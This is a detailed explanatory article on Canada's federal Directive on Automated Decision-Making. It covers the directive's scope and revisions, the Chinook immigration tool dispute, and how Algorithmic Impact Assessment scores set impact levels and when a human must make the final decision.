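# Human intervention by impact level under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

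## What the directive is and whom it binds

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making is an internal rule of Canada's federal government. Since 1 April 2019, it has governed how federal departments may use software to make decisions about people and businesses, or to help officials make them. Before launching such a system, a department must complete a long questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), whose score places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines the safeguards: who reviews the system from outside, what the public is told about it, how much training staff receive, who must approve the launch, and how much a person must take part in each decision.

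The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets impact levels from Level I, for decisions with little or no impact, to Level IV, for decisions with very high impact. At Levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The wording of this rule had been practically the same since at least 2021. The current version of the directive dates from 24 June 2025. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide by Button, a firm that helps government teams complete the questionnaire, places the threshold for mandatory human intervention at Level III in that version too.

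The directive's scope depends on the term "administrative decision", which means a decision that an authorized federal official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative (the powers the Crown holds without a statute), and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing an application for a permit or benefit, deciding whether a person may enter Canada, appointing someone to a public service job, authorizing a drug for sale, and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The person or business subject to the decision is called the "client", even if the client is a suspect in an investigation.

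An "automated decision system" is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker, from a few fixed rules to machine learning. Because the definition includes assistance, the directive normally covers a system that only scores or summarizes files for an officer. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign every file.

### An internal rule with a statute behind it

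The Treasury Board is a committee of federal cabinet ministers. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Transition 2025 Briefing Book*, the Board typically meets weekly while Parliament sits, examines departments' spending plans, and sets government-wide rules on matters such as staffing and information technology. The Secretariat is the department of public servants that does the Board's work. It drafts the directive, maintains the questionnaire, and advises other departments on both.

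The Board's power to make such rules comes from Parliament. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) cites section 7 of the Financial Administration Act, which governs the federal government's finances and administration, and a clause of the Policy on Service and Digital, a broader Treasury Board policy on technology and services. Parliament voted only on the Act, not on the policy or directive under it.

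The directive is an instruction to departments from the body that manages them, not a statute. A Government of Canada slide deck from the third review describes a Treasury Board directive as setting "mandatory requirements for how federal government organizations must operate". Only departments have to follow it. A company that sells a scoring model to a department has no duties under the directive itself, so the department has to secure what it needs, such as access to the software for testing, through the licence.

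The government can also change the directive without a bill. *Approval of proposed amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat briefing note, went to the Secretary of the Treasury Board, the Secretariat's senior official, for decision on 28 February 2023. The amendments took effect eight weeks later. This speed suits a fast-moving technology, but it also lets the government remove requirements quickly. In 2024, the Secretariat proposed a change that needed no parliamentary vote, which was to drop the duty to release the source code of government-owned systems, arguing that other federal source code no longer had to be released.

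### Why the government wrote it

The Government of Canada's chronology, *Progress on AI in government*, traces the directive to a white paper on artificial intelligence that officials began in October 2016 and developed in the open with academics and civil society. Drafting of the directive started in October 2017. According to its preamble, the directive responds to departments' growing interest in using artificial intelligence to make or support administrative decisions, and is meant to keep that use compatible with administrative law.

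Officials from the immigration and benefits departments took part in developing the directive from the start. A workshop in January 2018 drew more than 100 participants, including officials from the immigration department, the border agency and Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs large federal benefit programmes. The Canada Revenue Agency also attended, though the directive does not bind it. The following month, the immigration and benefits departments joined a smaller session to design the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's wiki page, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, still lists a "Draft 1.0" from 2018. That year officials held consultations on the directive and the questionnaire in Toronto and Montreal, and also consulted the federal Privacy Commissioner. According to The Hill Times' *AI expected to allow bureaucrats to work smarter,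 not harder* (2019), Natalie McGee, an executive director at the Treasury Board, led the work, and the government unveiled the result on 4 March 2019.

The directive's main idea comes from procedural fairness, the administrative law principle that a public body must decide fairly as well as correctly. As the 2021 and 2023 texts define it, the law requires more fairness when a decision is more significant and has a greater effect on the person's rights and interests. A refused parking permit might call for a short letter. Someone who faces removal from the country may have a claim to notice of the case against them, a chance to answer it, and reasons.

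The directive divides that sliding scale into four impact levels. Each level describes likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. These effects tend to be reversible and brief at Level I, likely reversible and short-term at Level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV.

A court considers what fairness required for one person in one case, but under the directive, a system receives a single impact level in advance for all the cases it will handle. That level can't reflect how a decision affects a particular person. A benefit decision may mean a few weeks' delay for most applicants but the loss of a home for one of them, and the system's level will be the same for all.

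### The versions since 2019

The directive has changed three times since it took effect, so a statement about it may be true of only some versions.

| Version | Date | Time allowed for compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 April 2019 | Until 1 April 2020 |
| After the first review | 1 April 2021 | No new transition period |
| After the third review | 25 April 2023 | New systems until 25 October 2023; existing systems until 25 April 2024 |
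| After the fourth review | 24 June 2025 | Systems from before that date until 24 June 2026, according to Button |

The 2021 version strengthened the provisions on transparency and quality assurance and tidied the references to other policies. It applied only to external services (those provided to the public) and called for a review every six months. That schedule proved unworkable, and the Secretariat completed only three reviews in the four years from April 2019 to April 2023. The second produced guidance for departments but no new text.

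The third review was more substantial than the first two. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies listed the directive's scope, the frequency of its reviews and the timing of AIA publication among the problems to solve. Officials then consulted more than 30 groups between April and November 2022. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), a notice from the Chief Information Officer of Canada to the heads of departments, describes the resulting changes. The directive now covered internal services such as hiring, performance management and security screening, so public servants could also be clients. Departments had to publish the AIA, and at least a summary of any peer review, before launching a system. The directive would be reviewed every two years, or sooner if the Chief Information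 Officer decided to.

AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the 2023 text, which gives existing systems extra time to comply with only some of the new duties. The grace period applies to five subsections, which cover explanations to clients, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for assessing how a measure affects different groups of people.

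The Secretariat consulted on the fourth review from 19 November 2024 to 8 January 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording beside the existing text, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives the reasons for the changes. The proposals included requiring the responsible assistant deputy minister to approve each AIA, departments to send the Secretariat a signed summary of compliance before launch, and staff to record each time a human overrode the system.

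The government adopted a revised directive on 24 June 2025. A Government of Canada chronology describes the revision as providing more transparency about systems and their impacts, stronger senior-level accountability, better testing and monitoring, and more consistency with related policies. This description is consistent with the 2024 proposals but too general to show which were adopted or how they were worded, so the proposals are best read as evidence of what the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted in late 2024. A new questionnaire came with the revision, and the old one remained available on the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page until the end of 2025.

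The June 2025 revision is the latest amendment listed in the official chronology. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) still refers departments to the directive before they adopt AI.

### Who answers for a system

The 2023 text of the directive assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system, or to someone else whom the deputy head names. (The deputy head is the senior public servant in charge of a department, and an assistant deputy minister is one rank below.) This official must complete and publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), apply the safeguards for the resulting level, have the data tested for bias, consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, and ensure that people can intervene where the level requires it. Assigning these duties to programme heads makes sense because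 they control budgets and staff and cannot easily blame the IT branch. However, it also means that the official who scores the risk often has the strongest interest in running the system.

Under the 2023 text, the deputy head must approve a Level III system before launch and the Treasury Board must approve a Level IV system, but Levels I and II need no approval. The 2024 proposal would have required the assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II. Button describes the current directive as requiring the deputy minister's authorization at Levels II and III, which matches neither the 2023 text nor the proposal. A department should check the official text before relying on that description.

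The Chief Information Officer of Canada, who works in the Secretariat, issues guidance and maintains the questionnaire. A department that cannot meet a requirement may seek an exception. According to the Government of Canada guide, these requests go to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board after the assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved them.

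### Which bodies it leaves out

The directive applies to departments as defined in the Financial Administration Act, about 97 institutions by the guide's count. It does not cover provinces, municipalities, or some federal bodies whose own statutes exempt them from the Treasury Board's authority on these matters, notably the Canada Revenue Agency. Button calls the agency one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. If that is right, a good share of the automated decisions Canadians encounter, those about their taxes, fall outside the directive. The guide also lists two other excluded bodies: Invest in Canada Hub, which has a similar statutory exemption, and the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not a "department" under the Act, although the Department of National Defence is.

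The 2021 and 2023 texts also exclude seven Agents of Parliament, including the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed deleting that exclusion. The 24 June 2025 version of the guide does not list the Agents among the excluded bodies. This is consistent with the proposal having been adopted but does not confirm it, because the guide's list gives only examples.

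National security systems are also outside the directive, under the Policy on Service and Digital. The guide still urges departments that use these systems for administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without harming national security.

### Sanctions on paper

Under the 2023 text, a department that breaks the directive can face any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The text refers to a separate Treasury Board document, the Framework for the Management of Compliance, for details. That document has one appendix on consequences for institutions and another on consequences for individuals, so an official could also be personally disciplined. These measures are internal to the government and at the Board's discretion. They give the client no compensation and no right to have the decision reversed. The directive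 only requires the department to tell clients about any existing ways to challenge a decision.

The 2024 proposals would have removed the section on consequences. The Secretariat said the section duplicated what the Policy on Service and Digital already covered, and that other directives under that policy took the same approach.

### Digital Transformation Canada

In September 2026 the government reorganized offices connected to the directive. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced Digital Transformation Canada, a new organization under Joël Lightbound, the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. Lexpert's *Ex-Google CFO Patrick Pichette to lead Digital Transformation Canada* dates the launch to 3 September. The organization combines Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, with "selected functions" from three other departments, including the Treasury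 Board Secretariat.

The announcement does not transfer responsibility for the directive. It does not mention the directive, the AIA or the Chief Information Officer, and the priorities it lists concern building, buying and sharing technology. The Logic likewise reported that the organization would absorb Shared Services Canada, the Canadian Digital Service (a team that develops software for departments) and other teams that ran federal applications and virtual services. The phrase "selected functions" is vague and could still include the staff who write guidance and maintain the questionnaire. Even then, the Treasury Board would keep the power to issue and amend the directive, because that power comes from the Financial Administration Act, which a reorganization of staff does not alter.

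## Deciding whether a system is covered

Only a system within the directive's scope needs an AIA and an impact level, so a department has to settle scope first. The Government of Canada's scope guide sets five conditions, and a system must meet all of them. They amount to these questions:

1. Is there an administrative decision about a client?
2. Does the system make that decision, or an assessment that feeds into it, by replacing or assisting someone's judgment?
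3. Is the system in production?
4. Did the department develop or procure it after 1 April 2020, or significantly modify an older system since then?
5. Does the directive bind the institution?

The department answers these questions itself. It can ask the Treasury Board Secretariat for advice, and under the guide it should consult its own lawyers if it is unsure whether a decision is administrative.

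### A decision about a client

Much government work involves no administrative decision. The guide's examples are research, programme evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents. A department can use AI for these without applying the directive, but it must still follow privacy, security and information management rules. The guide encourages departments to consider complying voluntarily when a system is outside the directive's scope, such as one that supports policy decisions.

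The client may be a foreigner who has never been to Canada, and the decision need not be final. Opening an investigation into someone's conduct counts, even if investigators later clear them.

### Full and partial automation

The directive applies to both full and partial automation. Automation is full when the system makes the decision about the client on its own. It is partial when the system contributes to the decision by giving an officer information, producing an analysis that influences the officer, or making one of several decisions that lead to the final one. The system is covered even when an officer reviews its decision afterwards or makes the final decision.

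The human-intervention rule would make little sense if an officer's final decision removed a system from the directive's scope. The directive requires that decision at Levels III and IV, so a department would avoid the peer review, training and approval requirements for its riskiest systems by obeying the rule. A practical reason to cover these systems is that an officer who has seen a "high risk" label may read the file differently. Bitar and colleagues warned in the third review that automation bias, people's tendency to follow a system's output without enough scrutiny, may interfere with human oversight.

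The test is whether the system replaces or assists human judgment, discretion or critical thought, regardless of the technology it uses. The guide excludes systems that automate calculations or apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, such as a programme's minimum age of 18.

This makes the origin of a rule important. Suppose a program sends every applicant with less than five years' residence to a separate queue. If a regulation sets the five-year line, the program is probably outside the directive. The same code is probably covered if officers chose five years because their experience suggested that newer residents' files need more checking, since the guide includes systems whose rules people developed from experience and judgment. A program can therefore refuse an under-age applicant with no human involved and still fall outside the directive.

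### Production, dates and institutions

A system is in production when it is in use and affects real clients. This includes a pilot or beta test whose outputs contribute to decisions about even a few people. A model is not in production if it runs on sample data, or in a laboratory where nobody uses its results to decide real cases. The guide leaves research out because the requirements might burden researchers and discourage experiments. A team that intends to launch still has to plan for compliance while it develops and tests the system.

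Under the fourth question, older systems are exempt only while they stay much the same. A department must treat an old system as new if it upgrades the system's analytical capabilities, applies it to a different population of clients, uses it to deliver another service, or gives it to a second department for that department's own service. Security patches, routine maintenance and moving the system unchanged to cloud hosting do not make it new. Retraining a model is exempt only if it does not significantly affect its analytical capabilities or functioning, and the department must judge what is significant. A covered system that changes significantly needs a new AIA.

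The fifth question excludes the Canada Revenue Agency and the other bodies outside the Treasury Board's authority. It may no longer exclude the Agents of Parliament. The June 2024 edition of the Government of Canada guide named them as excluded, but the 2025 edition does not.

### How the scope has changed

The 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applied only to external services, and within those only to systems "used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". This included systems for employment insurance and passport decisions but excluded tools that ranked candidates for government jobs. It arguably also excluded tools that scored a file without recommending anything.

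Ministers' offices, academics and journalists criticized the exclusion of internal services, and revelations about AI in government hiring added to the pressure. In the spring of 2022, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed wording that covered "external or internal services". The April 2023 text had the same effect because it omitted the line on services.

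Officials first proposed to cover any system used to "support" a decision. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a summary of the 20 submissions it received, most respondents agreed with the aim but wanted to know what "support" meant, and there was concern that the word would greatly expand the directive's scope. Officials replaced it with the idea of an assessment, which was to be the threshold for partial automation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text therefore covers a system that makes the decision or produces "a related assessment about a client".

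The guide counts a system as partial automation even if it only "provides information to an officer". This is a lower threshold than the word "assessment" suggests, and it is close to the "support" that the drafters had dropped. A department could therefore cite the directive's text for a narrower reading than the one a critic could draw from the guide.

Neither the 2021 nor the 2023 text defined production. In November 2024, the Government of Canada proposed to define it as being in use with impacts on real clients, including during beta or user testing, and to exclude systems used solely for research and experimentation. The guide's 2025 edition uses almost the same words, whereas the 2024 edition described systems "performing their intended purpose on client information in the real world". The difference could matter for a silent trial, in which a model scores real applications but no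 officer sees the scores. The 2024 edition's wording could be read to include such a trial, but the newer wording fairly clearly excludes it.

The exclusion of national security systems has changed mainly in wording. The 2021 text excluded them expressly, while the 2023 text and the 2024 proposal leave the exclusion to the Policy on Service and Digital. A department that voluntarily follows the directive for such a system may be able to publish an AIA, because the Secretariat designed the questionnaire to avoid releasing sensitive information. The directive has covered the security screening of employees since 2023, so a screening tool probably falls within it unless the tool is itself a national security system.

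### Five examples

The table shows how the test applies to five kinds of system, assuming that each is recent, in production and run by a department subject to the directive. "Official" marks an example from the guide, and "inference" marks a conclusion drawn from the guide's general rules.

| System | Inside the directive | Outside the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility model | Reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer (official) | Applies a minimum age that the regulations clearly set (official) |
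| Triage tool | Sorts applications by complexity, using machine-defined criteria (official) | Sorts applications by age or province under rules in legislation (official) |
| Public chatbot | Assesses whether a person qualifies and passes the result to an officer (inference) | Directs a client to government websites (official) |
| Language model that summarizes | Summarizes client information for an officer who is determining eligibility (official) | Summarizes an unclassified news article for colleagues (official) |
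| Fraud-risk flag | Estimates the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent (official) | Measures fraud across a whole programme for an evaluation (inference) |

The chatbot is the least settled of the five. It might ask a member of the public a few questions and reply that they probably don't qualify for a benefit. That answer assesses the person's case and may lead them to give up, even though no official has decided anything and there may never be an application. If the questions only restate clear criteria from a regulation, the chatbot is probably not covered. If it has to interpret the person's circumstances, there is a good argument that it is covered, but the guide has no example that settles it. A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action is clearly covered.

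The guide includes summaries produced by a model, regardless of how much the officer depends on them. The summarizing model recommends nothing, so a department might think of it as an office tool like a spell-checker, but an officer who relies on a summary may never see the details it leaves out.

The fraud flag may lead only to an investigator looking at the file. That is enough for the system to be covered, because launching an investigation can itself be an administrative decision. The guide also includes facial recognition that selects people for additional scrutiny.

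### The dispute over Chinook

Officers at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) use a tool called Chinook to work through applications. IRCC describes it as a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from the department's Global Case Management System in a more user-friendly way, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. According to Mondaq's *Use of AI in Canadian Immigration*, officers use Chinook for visitor visas and for work and study permits, and their notes on a file usually record its use. Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account, describes it as software for processing applications in bulk and distinguishes it from the department's automated triage.

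*CIMM* (2024), IRCC's briefing note on Chinook, reports that the tool increased efficiency by 18% to 30% in the department's December 2020 sample study of overseas offices. The note attributes the gain to less waiting on slow systems and connections and to a shorter review time for each application. The reported range does not separate the two effects. Shorter reviews are more contentious than faster loading because officers may be spending less time on the evidence.

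The department argues that Chinook falls outside the directive because the tool uses no AI or advanced analytics for decision-making and has no built-in decision-making algorithms. Officers make the decisions, and the department calls Chinook a processing aid. IRCC accepts that the directive matters to its other tools. The 2024 note describes its advanced analytics and automation systems as independent of Chinook and says the department routinely reviews them for alignment with the directive.

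Lawyers were concerned partly about secrecy. For its article *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, The Logic asked IRCC why it had not disclosed Chinook to the public or directly to applicants, why some of the tool's files could not be saved, and how it made sure officers used the tool correctly. The department did not answer directly and pointed to documents filed in the Federal Court. Its spokesperson, Isabelle Dubois, called Chinook a standalone tool that streamlines administrative steps, and said all the information in it was available in the department's system of record. IRCC maintained that Chinook was not a decision-making tool, although it has a "decision-maker module".

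The dispute also reached the House of Commons immigration committee, where a witness complained that Chinook had been created without legal oversight, had kept no notes of officers' decisions and had not required officers to look at applicants' evidence (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). He asked the government to stop using it until someone had shown it to be free of bias. His request assumed that the tool used artificial intelligence to select applications, which IRCC denies, but his complaints about notes and evidence do not depend on that assumption. This was one witness's view, not a finding of the committee. In its 2024 note, IRCC also addresses recommendations from the committee's 8th and 12th reports. It says that experienced users train officers before they get access to the tool, and that manuals and recorded videos are also available.

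Bellissimo Law Group (2026), an immigration law firm, concedes that Chinook may not be a predictive model but argues that the tool still structures how officers review a file. The firm argues that the proper test is whether a system "influences adjudicative reasoning".

The directive's definitions support part of that argument. A system can be covered even if it does not use AI and even if an officer makes the final decision, so IRCC's two most prominent points do not settle whether the directive applies. By contrast, at least one Federal Court ruling treated the use of AI as irrelevant because an officer had made the decision, according to a summary by CILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

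IRCC's better argument is that Chinook rearranges information on a screen, which is not an assessment. This argument was strong under the 2021 text, which covered only systems that recommended or made a decision. It is weaker now that the guide includes systems that provide information to an officer, although the guide's closest example involves information from multiple sources, and IRCC says Chinook displays data from one. However, IRCC's *OLLO — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) refers to keywords for "indicator management" within Chinook. If those keywords direct an officer's attention to some files or details over others, they look more like assistance with judgment than a plain display does.

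IRCC's strongest defence may be that Chinook predates the April 2020 cut-off, since the witness said it has been in use since 2018. In that case, the directive would apply only if the department had significantly modified the tool after the cut-off, for example by upgrading its functions or extending it to a new group of applicants. Chinook probably does assist judgment on the guide's broad reading, so its status would depend on whether the department made such changes.

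### What a department avoids

A system outside the directive does not need an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Under the 2023 text, the department is also exempt from the specific duties to test the system's data and model for unintended bias before launch, monitor its outcomes, and publish information on its effectiveness. If the system would have been rated Level II or higher, the department is also exempt from having to obtain a peer review, tell clients that an automated system will be involved, and give a meaningful explanation with each refusal.

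Requiring a human to make the final decision would change little for Chinook, since IRCC already says that officers decide every application. Applicants would gain more from the notice and testing requirements. If Chinook had scored Level II, IRCC would have had to tell applicants about the tool through the channels they used to apply and have an outside expert review it. The 2023 text requires neither at Level I, but IRCC would still have had to publish the AIA and a general explanation of the tool's role.

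The 2023 text does not require a department to publish its conclusion that a system is outside the directive, or its reasons. Applicants and their lawyers may therefore learn of the system only from officers' notes, a court file or a journalist.

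## Scoring a system to find its impact level

A department with a covered system next completes the AIA, which anyone can try online. In the October 2025 edition of its page on the tool, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat counts 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, which covers consultation as well as measures to reduce risk. The risk points add up to a raw impact score of up to 169, and the mitigation points add up to a separate score of up to 75.

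The team completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so many questions come in two forms. For example, a team states at the design stage whether it will have a process for clients to challenge a decision, and before launch whether it has one. This wording comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), which lists the new questions from the fourth review but not their points.

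### What earns points

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% | Does the project attract intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% | Is there a non-automated alternative if the system is down for a long time? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% | Will the process be hard to interpret or explain? |
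| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% | Which listed fields does the decision concern? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% | Can the effects of the decision be reversed? |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% | Does the system use personal information? |

Data and impact together account for 107 of the 169 points. The data questions include the security classification of the input, who collected it, and whether the system draws on several sources or connects to other IT systems. In the impact area, the team uses a four-step scale, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", to rate the decision's possible effects on rights and freedoms, equality and privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems. Other questions cover how long the effects could last and what could happen to people the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

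The only scored question about the decision lists eight boxes, including social assistance, licensing, employment, and "access and mobility", which covers immigration. The question is worth at most eight points, which suggests one point per box. If so, a decision about someone's right to stay in Canada scores the same on this question as one about a commercial fishing licence, and only the impact ratings can distinguish them.

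Consultation is worth up to 10 of the 75 mitigation points. The other 65 come from 37 questions on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as whether the team tests its data for bias, records every recommendation the system makes, and has completed a privacy impact assessment.

### From points to a level

If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise, the score stays the same. The Secretariat calls the result the current score. This score, as a percentage of the 169 points, determines the impact level.

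The first two columns below give the Secretariat's bands. The other two apply them to whole-number raw scores.

| Impact level | Percentage band | Raw scores within the band | Raw scores that fall one level after the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level I | 0% to 25% | 0 to 42 | None |
| Level II | 26% to 50% | 44 to 84 | 44 to 49 |
| Level III | 51% to 75% | 87 to 126 | 87 to 99 |
| Level IV | 76% to 100% | 129 to 169 | 129 to 149 |

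Suppose a department wants a tool that recommends to officers which benefit claims to refuse, and the tool's raw impact score is 95. That is 56.2% of the maximum of 169, so the tool starts at Level III. If the department has 59 mitigation points, or 78.7% of the maximum, it gets no deduction. The tool stays at Level III, and an officer must make the final decision on each claim.

One more mitigation point brings the department to exactly 80%, so the tool deducts 14.25 points and the current score becomes 80.75, or 47.8%. The system is now at Level II, where the directive no longer requires a human to make the final decision. Its raw score and its effects on claimants have not changed.

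The same thing can happen to any raw score from 87 to 99, about a third of the scores in Level III's range. At Level IV, about half the scores can fall to Level III, but both levels require a human decision. The threshold depends on the maximum number of mitigation points in the edition of the questionnaire that a department uses. If the Secretariat raised the maximum from 75 to 77, a department would need 62 points instead of 60.

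Because the deduction is all or nothing, a department with 60 mitigation points gets the same deduction as one with all 75, while a department with 59 gets none. A department could therefore earn none of the 10 points for consultation and still qualify. The deduction also grows with the risk, so the same safeguards take 6 points off a raw score of 40 and 24 points off a raw score of 160.

The measures don't have to address the risks that produced the raw score. A system could score highly because its decisions are hard to reverse, and its department could earn the deduction largely through record-keeping and privacy measures. Those measures may be worthwhile, but they wouldn't make a wrong refusal easier to undo.

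The Secretariat states that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change the level, and that only a new AIA can. However, the assessment before launch is a new AIA, so some of the work a department did because its first score was high, such as analysing the data for effects on different groups, can earn mitigation points in the second assessment.

### Results between two bands

The published bands have gaps between them. Raw scores of 85 (50.3%) and 86 (50.9%) are above Level II's upper limit of 50% but below Level III's lower limit of 51%. Scores of 43, 127 and 128 fall into the other gaps.

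The Secretariat's page gives no rounding rule. If the tool rounds to the nearest whole percentage, a score of 85 falls in Level II and a score of 86 in Level III. If it treats everything above 50% as Level III, both scores require a human decision. If it drops the decimals, neither does. Raw scores of 100 and 101 are also uncertain, because they come to 50.3% and 50.8% after the deduction.

The tool is open source, so its scoring code can show which level a given version assigns to a score that falls in a gap between the published bands. The Government of Canada introduction to the code explains only how answers are weighted. The internal name of each answer ends in the number of points it carries, so "item1-3" is the first option and is worth three points. A department whose score falls in a gap can rely on the level the tool displays, but someone working by hand from the published bands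 cannot reproduce it.

### How an officer affects the score

One question is whether the automation will be full or partial. Partial automation added two points to the raw score in Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the published assessment of a model that sorts recalculations of employment insurance benefits. The department used version 0.10.0 of the tool, whose layout matches that of an earlier edition with 126 risk points and 46 mitigation points.

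That assessment does not show how many points full automation would earn. If it earned four, for instance, keeping an officer would have lowered the result by two points out of 126, or 1.6 percentage points. Other questions also concern the division of work between people and software, including whether the system makes assessments that require judgment or discretion and whether it does something that no human would otherwise do. Employment and Social Development Canada answered no to both and received no points for either.

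Human involvement also counted as mitigation in that version. A department earned two points if staff could override the system's decisions and one point if it logged those overrides. These three points, out of 46, could decide whether the department reached the 80% threshold of 37 points. For example, a system with a raw score of 70 out of 126 (55.6%) was at Level III if its department had only 35 mitigation points from other measures. Adding the override and its log brought the department to 38 points and lowered the score to 59.5 (47.2%), which is Level II.

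Keeping an officer can therefore lower the score that determines whether the directive requires one. The direct effect on the score is probably small, but the indirect effect through the deduction can lower the system by a whole level. The 2025 list of questions keeps the one about logging overrides, drops the separate one about allowing them, and adds one about training staff on automation bias. If the log is still worth one point, it could be the sixtieth point in the worked example above, and the department would then no longer be required to have officers decide.

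Departments can limit the harm from this circularity by keeping their assessments up to date. Suppose full automation carries three more points than partial automation, and a system scores 84 with an officer in place. The system is at Level II, so the department may remove the officer. Doing so changes how the system functions, so the department must update the AIA. The new score is 87, which puts the system at Level III and requires the department to bring the officer back. This protection fails if the department removes the officer without updating the assessment.

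### When a team does not know the answer

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells teams to "select the lowest score option" when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because teams get no credit for safeguards they cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, where a team that does not know whether a risk exists gets the same score as one that has ruled it out.

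The effect can be large because some questions about basic facts carry many points. In version 0.10.0, a system received four points each for using data from several sources and for connecting to other IT systems. A system with 68 of the 126 points scored 54%, which put it at Level III. If the team did not yet know the answers to those two questions, the instruction reduced the score to 60 points, or 47.6%, which put the system at Level II.

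Teams are most likely to face such gaps at the start of design, when they may not have chosen the data or the supplier. The Secretariat gives no reason for the instruction, which may be meant to spare projects from heavy requirements based on guesses. The assessment before launch should update the answers with what the team has learned since. But some risks, such as how long a wrong decision will affect someone, can remain unknown at launch. A rule that protected clients would require teams to score an unknown risk at the highest option until they knew more.

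The 2025 questions deal with part of this problem. Teams can now answer "unsure" when asked whether their training and testing data represent the clients and whether biases in the data could lead to discrimination, but they must explain why. Whether this also corrects the score depends on how many points "unsure" carries. If it carries none, the department has to disclose its uncertainty but can still get a lower score because of it.

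### How the questions and weights have changed

The Government of Canada built the first version of its assessment before the directive took effect. That version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions and reported a separate percentage for each of five criteria: effects on individuals and entities, effects on government institutions, data management, procedural fairness, and complexity. A reader could therefore see that a project did badly on procedural fairness even if it did well on data management. Later versions combined all the risks into one total.

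OECD OPSI's catalogue entry *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* says the 2019 version had around 60 questions. An undated edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page lists 48 risk questions and 33 mitigation questions. By May 2024, the Secretariat counted 51 and 34. The 15% deduction rule and the four percentage bands were the same in May 2024 as in October 2025, but the underlying points have changed considerably.

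| Area | Maximum points, May 2024 | Share of risk total | Maximum points, October 2025 | Share of risk total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 21% | 22 | 13% |
| System | 0 | 0% | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 6 | 5% | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 7 | 6% | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 42 | 33% | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 44 | 35% | 55 | 33% |
| **All risk** | **126** | | **169** | |
| **All mitigation** | **46** | | **75** | |

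The largest change is to the questions about the system and its algorithm, which rose from 5% of the risk points to 19%. In the earlier edition, the only question about the system was which capabilities it had, and the answer carried no points. The new questions cover who built and configured the system, whether it keeps learning while in use, and whether it relies on variables that could stand in for protected characteristics such as race. Consultation rose from 2 mitigation points to 10, and departments must now state whether they consulted the clients the system will affect most.

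Some questions moved from the mitigation side to the risk side. Version 0.10.0 gave departments two mitigation points for making someone accountable for the system's design and maintenance, a step most people would consider a minimum. The 2025 list places accountability in the section on the system, which counts towards the raw score, so having nobody accountable now probably raises that score. The question on controlling access to the system moved in the same way.

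The wording teams use to rate effects on people has also changed slightly. They used to rate what the effects on rights "will likely be" and now rate what those effects "may be". A serious but unlikely harm fits the new wording better, so the change should raise some ratings. On the other hand, in version 0.10.0 the government dropped a question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high.

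*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a study for the privacy research group World Privacy Forum, describes two earlier additions. The Secretariat added questions about personal information and about data from which a department has removed identifying details. In 2023 it also added an assessment of how systems affect different groups, based on Gender-based Analysis Plus.

These changes make scores from different editions hard to compare. A raw score of 70 was Level III under the 126-point edition and is Level II under the current one, and the questions also differ. A department that uses the new questionnaire to review an old assessment of an unaltered system may find that the system's level has changed.

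### Objections to a single total

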